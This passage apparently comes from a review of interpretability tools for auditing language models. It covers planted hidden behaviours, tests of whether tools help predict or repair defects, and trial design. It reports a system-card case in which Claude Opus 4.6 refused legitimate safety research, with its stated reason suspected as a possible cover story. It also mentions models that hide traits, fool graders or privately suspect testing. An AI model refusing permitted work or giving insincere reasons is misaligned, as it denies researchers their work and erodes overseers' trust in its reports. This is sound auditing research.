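The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until each behaviour appeared at a similar rate across its versions, a control that AuditBench lacks. Almost all versions came within six percentage points of the integrated one, and on unrelated prompts the behaviour appeared in only 0.14% of replies on average. The researchers also excluded the submarine models trained on documents from their main results, because an investigator could often identify the behaviour in OLMo's version just by reading the replies.

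The remaining models still differed greatly in how much the tools revealed. The tools were activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. Integrated DPO usually produced one of the two versions that were hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods depended on the behaviour, the tool and the original model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain these results. However, the researchers had the resources to check this only for the baking facts, which the tools could hardly detect in any version.

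Distillation had the largest effect. The researchers used each model as a teacher and trained a student on its replies, starting the student from the other open model. They did this because a student that starts from the same model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to them. An investigator using activation oracles found the right behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on the students, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained models. The rate for students ranged from 5.6% when the teacher was trained with DPO to 28.9% when the teacher was trained on example conversations.

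Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style, which leaves a separate trace in the activations. A student instead learns from the teacher's ordinary replies, in which the behaviour is only one feature among others. Whatever the reason, two teams could test the same activation oracle on models that mention submarines equally often and reach opposite conclusions about whether it works.

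Mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable remedy than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behaviour substantially harder to detect in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

#### Hard to read is not the same as realistic

The experiment shows only that the distilled models are harder to read, not that they are realistic or that 16.3% is the true accuracy. Nobody has measured how readable natural defects of equal strength are, so the defects in the distilled models may be harder to read than natural ones, or still too easy. In the main results, the tools also had the model from before the behaviour was planted, for comparison. They generally did worse without it, and an auditor looking for a natural defect will often have no suitable model to compare with.

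Careless planting can also make a defect harder to detect with interpretability tools. *How to train your model organism* reports new tests on 19 of these models, including two that each gave the false baking facts in about 71% of cases. One of the two had lost so much general ability that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation, and the logit lens showed fewer baking-related words in that model than in the other. Across all 19, the logit lens revealed more in models that had kept more of the original model's knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational quality (0.61).

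The same paper used DPO instead of the original method to retrain 80 models from *Pando*, which answer yes-or-no questions using hidden rules. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that regained the most general ability. These are correlations, and the training method could affect both general ability and readability without one causing the other. But they make it unsafe to assume that results on planted defects are always too optimistic, or that subtracting a fixed amount from a tool's score would correct them.

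### Behaviours that nobody planted

Testing the tools on natural behaviour avoids these problems, but nobody knows the right answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Researchers can check the prediction by changing the input and running the model again. This standard, called counterfactual simulatability, comes from earlier work on models' explanations of themselves.

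They built a system called CHIVE that finds suitable behaviours automatically, in four steps:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations between users and chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model will use to decide whether a given answer shows the behaviour.
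3. An investigator agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It repeats this with about 10 to 15 different edits.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard the investigations with low scores.

In one of the conversations, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script that contained this function:

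```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` produces a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds it down, and adds 2, so the result is a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator changed only the parameter names, to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in just 1 of 30. The names `upper` and `lower` also produced the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. Gemma had evidently relied on what the names suggested instead of the arithmetic.

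Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator thought those edits worth testing. The researchers removed claims with vague causes, edits whose effect they could not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

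#### No uplift from three tools

A predictor agent then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also query an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. All three kinds of tool had helped auditors in at least some earlier tests on planted defects.

The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

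| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped Gemini do better than it did with the conversation alone, and two made it do considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Varying the number of requests and the number of tokens each one covered did not help either.

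The tools did change some of the predictors' answers. Claude Opus 4.8 changed its yes-or-no answer on between 8% and 16% of the claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. Most changes were towards "this edit will make no difference". With the natural-language autoencoder, the model's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

One of the misleading cases came from an earlier run. A user had asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The autoencoder's texts repeatedly mentioned examples of famous streamers. Since xqc is one, the predictor concluded that Gemma had produced the name by itself and that the default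 did not matter. Without those texts, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

The texts also rarely connected a cause with its effect. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour. For three of these claims (0.6%), the autoencoder's texts explicitly stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Reading the texts for every token, instead of only the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation. The researchers did not make the same count for the other two tools.

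They suggest that planted defects are easier because they put something in the activations that does not belong there. In the game of Taboo, an auditor can find "tree" by looking for a concept that is active although nobody has mentioned it. In the `randomNum` case, the cause is the words `max` and `min`, which anyone can see in the prompt. The auditor needs to know that these words led to the error, but the tools' outputs usually don't show that connection.

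### Limits of the null result

CHIVE differs from the earlier auditing games in its task as well as in the origin of the behaviour. The auditor in an auditing game has to discover what is wrong with a model, while the predictor in CHIVE already knows what the model did and has to judge one proposed cause. A tool could work well for the first task and badly for the second, whether or not the defect was planted. To isolate the effect of planting, researchers would have to give predictors the same task for planted and natural behaviours, which Karvonen and colleagues did not do.

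The predictors were also limited to reading activations. The researchers ruled out steering and all other interventions, because a predictor that can change the prompt or the activations can more or less run the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. The null result therefore does not apply to steering, or to methods that trace how one part of a network affects another. Such methods may be better suited to questions about causes.

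Nobody knows the best score a predictor could achieve, and some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. If the best possible score were 0.83, a score of 0.82 from the conversation alone would leave a tool almost no room to help, but if it were 0.98, failing to beat 0.82 would count much more heavily against the tool. Comparing each tool with the conversation-only predictor shows which tools help, but not how much help was possible.

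Anyone who can run the model could answer every question in the test by making the edit and looking at the result, as CHIVE did for about $2 per investigation. Karvonen and colleagues accept that a good score would therefore have no practical use in itself. They defend the test as a proxy, because the questions for which people most need interpretability tools, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested, have no known answers to score against.

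In a blog post about the study, the researchers add that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd turn in a short story. They suggest that more complicated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer representation for a tool to read. They still find it discouraging that the tools failed on simple behaviours whose causes could be checked.

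CHIVE also covers only causes in the prompt. It can show that the names `max` and `min` cause Gemma to make mistakes, but not what in Gemma's training made it rely on names. The best-known success of a tool on a natural defect involved a cause in training.

### The replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this defect with their natural-language autoencoder before Anthropic released the model. In their example, the user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The mention of vodka does not seem to explain the switch, because the autoencoder's texts referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

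They then counted mentions of languages in the texts for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each case the texts mentioned the eventual language well before the model began to use it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero. Random inventions would not have matched the language of a reply the model had not yet written, even though the autoencoder sometimes invents details.

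Because these references were so persistent and came so early, the team suspected that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues, which led them to the training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies.

A tool had helped trace a natural defect to its source, which none of the planted-defect experiments could demonstrate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as an advantage of a tool that works without being asked a question. They argue that it is hard to imagine what anyone would have asked an activation oracle to learn that the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

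#### Could someone have guessed?

Karvonen and colleagues doubted that the tool had been necessary. They took four case studies from the autoencoder paper and described each behaviour without its cause. They then asked two older Claude models, trained before the paper came out, for their five best explanations, ten times per model. A judge recorded where the published cause first appeared in each list.

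| Behaviour | Cause reported in the case study | Opus 4.1: first guess / first three | Opus 4.5: first guess / first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in another language | Translated prompts with untranslated replies in the training data | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Reports the right answer when a calculator returns a wrong one | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model plans the rhyme in advance | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
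| Keeps repeating a wrong answer after working out the right one | The model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

Each cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that, before they used the autoencoder, they already suspected memorisation was behind the wrong answers in the last row. The paper that reports the guessing test has four authors, three of whom had also worked on the autoencoder and so had no obvious reason to play down its value.

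The test is less damaging to the tool than it appears from the figures. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the details they chose could have hinted at the answers. Someone also still has to find out which of the five guesses is right. Anthropic could have done this fairly easily for the Russian replies by searching its training data for English prompts with foreign-language replies. An auditor without access to the data would have needed another way to choose between the guesses.

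Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could find a roughly correct explanation for nearly any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If they are right, an auditor who already knows about a behaviour needs more help choosing between explanations than thinking of them. CHIVE tested the ability to choose between explanations, and the tools did not help. They could still help auditors notice unexpected behaviours, for example by flagging strange texts across thousands of conversations. Neither CHIVE nor the guessing test measured this use.

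#### When the conversation is the thing in doubt

Reading the conversation is not enough to answer some questions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model, describes cases where the model refused to help with legitimate safety research. In one case, a user wanted to make test prompts more realistic so that a model could not tell it was being tested. Opus 4.6 refused, and its written reasoning described the request as deceptive. A sparse autoencoder showed features for harmful and deceptive requests on the user's text, before the reply began, and an activation oracle's answers were consistent with this. So far, the tools had only confirmed what the model had written.

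But the model had also written that the work would undermine safety testing, which made little sense because the work was meant to improve the tests. Anthropic wondered whether this was a cover story, so it looked for features related to concealment or false excuses at that point in the reply. It found none of concern beyond those already active on the request. Reading the conversation could not have settled the question, because the doubtful statement was part of it. Editing the prompt might have shown what triggered the refusal, but not whether the stated reason was sincere.

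The tools' output is also weak evidence, since a sparse autoencoder may have no feature for the kind of concealment in question. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards do not compare the tools' findings with what a reader would have concluded from the conversation alone. They recommend treating causal claims based on a tool's output as no more than "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests with known answers.

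## From finding a defect to fixing it

After an auditor correctly explains why a model misbehaves, a developer still has to fix the model. Even the professional developers who agreed on the causes of bugs in `find` and `grep` often submitted patches that stopped the failure without correcting its cause. A model has no faulty line of code to rewrite, so the developer must first decide what to change, and each option requires different knowledge about the defect.

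### Four ways to repair a model

Take the classifier that labels a cow on a beach "camel" because of the sand. A developer could repair it in at least four ways:

| Repair | What the developer does | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training data | Adds photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, then retrains | Which property of the input misleads the model, and how to find or make examples that break the pattern |
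| Retrain with a penalty | Penalises the model during training when its answer depends on the background | Which part of each input should not matter, for example from an outline of every animal |
| Edit the weights | Changes selected weights so that sand no longer raises the score for "camel" | Which weights to change, and what the new output should be |
| Remove or steer an internal feature | Switches off or weakens the feature for sand whenever the model runs | Which feature carries the information, and what else depends on it |

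A developer can make the first two repairs without looking inside the model. The other two require knowing where in the weights or activations to intervene, so white-box tools ought to help most with those.

Retraining is often impractical for the people who first notice a defect. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) points out that such failures often first appear to users, and that retraining can lower a model's overall performance. It also argues that people disagree about which features are spurious, so a repair should let the developer choose how strongly to suppress a given feature.

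### Repairs that followed from a diagnosis

Three older studies, all on small networks, went from a diagnosis to a measured improvement.

#### Changing the photographs

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) studies a classifier that detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs that also showed a person, but only 41.2% in photographs without one. The paper's system, SPIRE, hides one kind of object and counts how often the classifier's prediction about another changes. This step needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Hiding the people changed the prediction about the racket 63% of the time, although the racket was still visible. A user then decides whether the pattern is legitimate. In one photograph, a saliency map suggested that the classifier did not rely on the player, but the classifier missed the racket once the researchers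 removed the player.

To repair the classifier, SPIRE adds edited photographs to the training data until people no longer predict rackets. The paper compares it with an earlier method that removes one of the two objects at random, using a set of 200 photographs:

| Photograph shows | Original set | After random removal | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
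| Person only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 |

In the original set, 90% of the photographs with a racket include a person, compared with 10% of those without. Random removal changes these figures to 62% and 33%, so a person still helps predict a racket. SPIRE makes both figures 50%. The edits can create a new shortcut. If a developer used grey boxes to cover people only in photographs with a racket, every grey box would indicate a racket.

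Plumb and Ribeiro's team searched about 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO, a standard photograph collection, found 29 strong patterns, and repaired them together. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed objects and false alarms. Average precision rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on balanced data, where the patterns no longer helped, and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on ordinary test photographs. The accuracy gap between photographs with and without the companion object shrank by 14% on average, so most of the dependence remained. A single strong pattern was easier to repair. For a classifier that recognised runways by their aeroplanes, the score rose from 48.9 to 83.2 on balanced data and fell by 2.2 points on ordinary photographs. The best earlier repair method slightly lowered the balanced score in both experiments.

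#### Switching off features of a text classifier

In *FIND* (2020), Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni let crowd workers choose which features of a text classifier to disable. Each classifier had 30 features, and the workers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated each feature. Ten workers judged which category the phrases suggested. If the majority disagreed with how the classifier used the feature, the researchers disabled that feature and retrained the last layer.

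One classifier had to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies, and it relied partly on gender. The researchers measured this bias separately for false positives and false negatives:

bias = |error rate for men − overall rate| + |error rate for women − overall rate|

Disabling about 11 features cut the bias in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163 and in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. The classifier's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that decreases with both kinds of error, fell from 0.950 to 0.934.

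The same procedure made a detector of abusive posts more biased, raising the false-positive figure from 0.232 to 0.303. The workers had kept many features that responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. One annotator then disabled every feature with gendered phrases, which lowered the false-positive figure to 0.205 but also lowered F1 from 0.783 to 0.743. The workers may have understood the word clouds, but a single feature could carry both a signal the researchers wanted and one they did not, so neither keeping nor disabling it fully fixed the model.

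Thirty word clouds are also few enough for a person to review. By contrast, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a task in which crowd workers look for 27 clearly faulty image patches among the 1,509 that a model uses for comparison.

#### Removing features without better data

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier that learned only gender would get every training example right, so the training data cannot reveal the mistake.

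They used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers. After reading texts that activated each feature, they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and switched them off. The table gives percentages on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Agrees with profession | Agrees with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
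|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Earlier concept-based method | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features off, then retrained on the same data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time, so the repair removed nearly all of the dependence. Switching off individual neurons worked much less well. Even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy on the worst group reached only 41.5%.

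This is good evidence that a white-box tool can make a repair possible when better data are unavailable. But Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves, having already chosen gender as the unwanted signal. They say the method works without knowing the signal in advance, and testing that claim would require judges who did not know it. The language model, Pythia-70M, was tiny even for 2024.

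### Recent repairs by people

Newer studies have put more people in the position of making the repair. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six users to repair models that first score concepts a person can read, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", and then combine the scores into a label. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with training photographs in which the background usually gave the answer away. The users marked the concepts they considered spurious. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, for two kinds of model:

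| Repair | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Remove the marked concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Remove them, then retrain on the same data | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Remove them, then retrain with CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removal alone hurt the second model, probably because it had only 10 to 30 concepts and depended heavily on the ones it lost. Ordinary retraining introduced new shortcuts. After users removed concepts such as "forest", the retrained model began to use "bamboo" as a sign of a landbird. CBDebug, the researchers' method, uses the marked concepts to estimate how much each training photograph fits the shortcut. It then gives more weight to photographs that contradict the shortcut and mixes unwanted backgrounds into those that fit it. The users' diagnosis therefore helped most when the researchers used it to change the training data as well as the model.

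Retraining on the same data helped Marks and colleagues, perhaps because they had already removed almost everything related to gender, whereas the bird model could still use other background concepts. The size of CBDebug's benefit is uncertain, since the 51.9% varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 16 points. People may not be essential, since accuracy on the worst group was 58.3% when a language model marked the concepts for the same kind of model.

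Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a more direct tool. It listed the sparse-autoencoder features behind an answer from the image-and-text model CLIP, and a slider let users remove a feature or make it up to twice as strong. CLIP had two known defects: writing on an object could override the rest of the picture, and changing a person's gender could change the job it predicted. All eight corrected the answers for both defects.

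But the participants were correcting single images with the right label on the screen, and some fixed the answer without finding the cause. One never recognised the problem with written text and tried features until the fourth attempt worked. Another amplified features related to bananas and cities until CLIP answered "Banana" and "Berlin". This resembles adding a line to the HTML function to return `"foo"` for one input. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were easy and that a fix for one image may not generalise. Several participants raised the same concern, and one asked for results on a full test set.

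Correcting a concept can also have little effect. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people who were confident they could diagnose skin diseases from images made 93 changes to a model's concepts, and 12 of them altered its diagnosis. People can control a model by changing a readable concept only if the model's output depends on that concept.

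### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Editing weights seems to depend most on knowing the right location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record its activations and the probability of "Seattle". In the paper's example, the probability is 0.923.
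2. Add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the recorded activations at one word and a few neighbouring layers.

The result is

tracing effect = (*p* restored − *p* noisy) ÷ (*p* original − *p* noisy)

where *p* is the probability of the true answer. An effect of 1 means that the restored activations bring back all of the lost probability, so they presumably carry the fact.

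The researchers then edited the model with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. For example, an edit might place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They measured success as

rewrite score = (*q* after − *q* before) ÷ (1 − *q* before)

where *q* is the probability of the new answer. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

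These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing. They covered four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

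#### Why the two locations can differ

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers read. A fact may enter the total mainly at layers 16 to 20, but a strong enough change at layer 6 can override it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, but did not test this explanation. The official patch for `find` likewise left the lines that caused the error unchanged.

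Causal tracing therefore shows where the information is, but a developer needs to know where an edit will have the desired effect. Tracing was still useful because it helped show which word's activations matter most, and ROME works better on average when it uses that word. The study covered only simple facts in models that are now old, so a learned rule such as "sand means camel" might behave differently.

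### Medical triage: information without correction

The edits to GPT-J worked, but Basu, Patel and colleagues reported a less successful case in *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026). The model's activations contained much of the information needed for the right answer, but most attempts to use it failed.

The task was to detect medical hazards in 400 short case descriptions. A doctor wrote 200 of them, including 132 hazards. The other 200 were real, anonymised messages from patients on Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, and included 12 hazards. Three doctors decided on the correct answers. Steerling-8B, a language model built around 33,732 readable concepts, detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%). Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 (45%).

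The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate hazards from harmless cases. On Qwen's activations at layer 23, it achieved an AUROC of 0.982, where 1 is perfect. They then tried to make the models' answers reflect this information:

- In Steerling, they set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to chosen values.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and raised its 20 most hazard-related features.
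- They used the logit lens to choose layer 22 of Qwen, and the probe to choose layer 23. At each of these layers, they subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for caught ones, and added the difference while the model wrote its answer.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
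| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen: sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Qwen: layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen: layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Qwen: layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

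The figures for Steerling cover only the vignettes the doctor wrote. Its best result came from suppressing the hazard concepts, the opposite of what their labels suggest, and random concepts did about as well. The corrections therefore seem to come from disturbing the model, and the model lost more correct answers than it gained.

Strong steering of Qwen did better, with a net gain of 15 cases, but still left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected. This gain may be overstated, because the researchers calculated the steering direction from the same cases they tested it on. They ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction corrected 3 misses and lost 9 caught hazards. The reported harm also counts only caught hazards that were lost. Qwen had correctly passed 216 harmless cases, and steering it towards "hazard" could have turned some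 into false alarms.

#### How large was the gap?

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's internal knowledge and its answers, but they calculate it by subtracting the share of hazards Qwen's answers caught from the probe's AUROC, which is a different kind of measure. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison, with the probe right in 96% of cases and Qwen's answers in 70%.

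The mix of cases may also have helped the probe. Most of the doctor's vignettes were hazards and almost none of the real messages were. Labelling all the doctor's vignettes hazards and all the real messages harmless would be right in 320 of the 400 cases (80%) without any medical knowledge. The probe did considerably better than that, but some of its success could come from differences in writing style.

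Another problem is how the researchers counted Qwen's errors. They searched its answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and overlooked wordings such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the measured share of hazards caught from 45% to 73%. So about half of the 79 "missed" hazards were probably not missed, and some corrections may have changed only the wording.

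The sparse autoencoder's lack of any effect is weak evidence against the method in general, because the researchers trained it on only 62,662 tokens and an average of 1,455 features were active at once instead of a handful. Its features may not have separated hazards from other information well enough for steering. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

The study shows that a probe can read information from a model without giving a developer a reliable way to correct the model's answers. It tested only changes made while the model was running, so retraining might work better. The study also suggests using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person, though this would not repair the model.

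### How to test a repair

Checking the input that exposed the failure is not enough, as the banana example shows. Hase and colleagues used two further scores that suit other repairs as well. The paraphrase score repeats the rewrite calculation on reworded prompts, for example with "is situated in" instead of "is located in". The neighbourhood score uses prompts that the edit should not affect. After an edit to a fact about Paris, a prompt about Marseille should give the same answer as before:

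neighbourhood score = 1 − (change in probability ÷ largest possible change)

For the cow classifier, the new inputs should include cows on beaches and camels on grass that were not used in the repair. They should also include other backgrounds, in case the model has replaced sand with something like the bamboo. Testing cows on grass and unrelated animals would show whether the repair had damaged answers that were already right. In a language model, testers should try to bring the old behaviour back, because the repair may only have hidden it, as most unlearning methods seem to do.

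A repair that passes both tests might still have been possible without the interpretability tool. A study should check this by having another developer attempt the repair without the tool but with the same time and data, perhaps by adding photographs of cows on beaches. In the professor-and-nurse experiment, training on balanced data did slightly better on the worst group than removing features and retraining. The sparse autoencoder could therefore be very useful to a developer who can't get balanced data, but others may not need it.

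An easier control is a sham repair of the same size. Without the random concepts in the triage study, the 17 corrected hazards could have looked like a modest success. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran a similar comparison on restaurant reviews, disabling ten of a classifier's 30 features at a time. Removing the ten that workers had rated worst raised F1 from 0.732 to 0.743, while removing the ten rated best lowered it to 0.676. The workers' judgements were therefore informative about which features to remove.

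## How to design a test of whether a tool helps people

A tool's uplift is the difference it makes to someone who already has the best ordinary means of doing the job:

uplift = success rate with ordinary means plus the tool − success rate with ordinary means alone

In an audit, the group without the tool can use ordinary methods such as chatting with the model, searching its training data and having a language model write test prompts. Both groups need the same time and money. If running an activation oracle costs $500 per audit, auditors without it should have $500 to spend on something else, such as more samples from the model. The comparison should also include the cost of building the tool, divided among the audits that will use it.

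Uplift in this sense can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the word because it implies an improvement and AI organisations use it inconsistently. Some mean any gain in human performance from AI, while others mean the help AI gives people planning harm. The paper's 33 guidelines are for trials in which some people have access to AI and others do not, but most apply equally well to trials of interpretability tools.

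### Choosing the comparison

A tool can look useful because the people without it had poor alternatives. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding how two models behave differently. Both methods start from the models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, and a program groups similar ones. A language model then summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The other method feeds the responses to a third model with a sparse autoencoder attached, and picks features that are active much more often on one model's responses than on the other's.

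A judge model checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, using two scores:

frequency = response pairs to which the hypothesis applies ÷ all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it names the right model ÷ pairs to which it applies

The two methods did about equally well on both scores and on ratings of how interesting their hypotheses were. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method produced the hypothesis that the preview version used tables to organise information. The sparse autoencoder produced the hypothesis that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which form such tables. The share of responses with tables did rise, from 0.7% to 13.9%. A researcher who had run only the sparse autoencoder could have presented this as a discovery that needed interpretability.

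The result is limited evidence against white-box tools, because this sparse autoencoder read the models' responses, not their activations. Neither method discovered that a version of Gemma 2 had been trained to assume its user was a woman, which rarely showed in its responses. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. Even the best ordinary method may find nothing when a defect is this well hidden, so a white-box tool could help a lot.

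Sheshadri and colleagues compared chat plus each tool with chat alone, so AuditBench does not quite measure uplift over the best ordinary method either. Their best black-box tool raised the success rate to 58%, and an auditor who can use it needs to know whether adding an activation oracle would help. Testing this would take an extra condition in which the auditor has both tools.

The two groups' software should also look alike. The guidelines recommend a placeholder interface for the group without AI, so that the effect of a better layout is not mistaken for the effect of the tool. In an audit, a third group could receive a sham version that shows features from an unrelated model. If the sham helps as much as the real tool, the benefit comes from having somewhere to start. Xia and colleagues could not rule out this explanation for their "mediocre" list.

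Auditors assigned to work without the tool must also not use it during the study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that participants may use commercial AI after hours or share information about the task. Sharing is especially damaging in an auditing game, because one participant who mentions the planted defect can spoil the test for everyone else working on that model. Supervised sessions reduce both risks.

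### What to record

The main outcome should be whether the auditor identified the right cause. If any correct observation counts, someone who only noticed chocolate in the recipes would get credit for finding the reward-model bias behind it. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a simple way to give partial credit. The researchers gave a model an odd behaviour that appeared only under a certain condition, such as replying in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. An agent received half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for the condition, or a quarter for a version that was too narrow. The agents were generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition, and a single pass mark would have hidden that difference.

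Average completion times can mislead when some audits fail. Suppose nine of ten auditors succeed with a tool, taking 40 minutes on average, and five of ten succeed without it, taking 30. Averaging only the successes would suggest that the tool slows people down, but the five who succeeded without it may have had the easiest defects. If the time limit was 60 minutes and each failure counts as 60, the averages are 42 minutes with the tool and 45 without.

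The trial should include both defective and clean models. Suppose one model in ten is defective, and a tool raises the detection rate from 50% to 70% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Among 100 models, auditors without the tool would flag 5 defective models and 4 or 5 clean ones. With it, they would flag 7 defective models and 18 clean ones, so most of the alarms would be false. A study that used only defective models would show the 20-point gain in detection but not the increase in false alarms.

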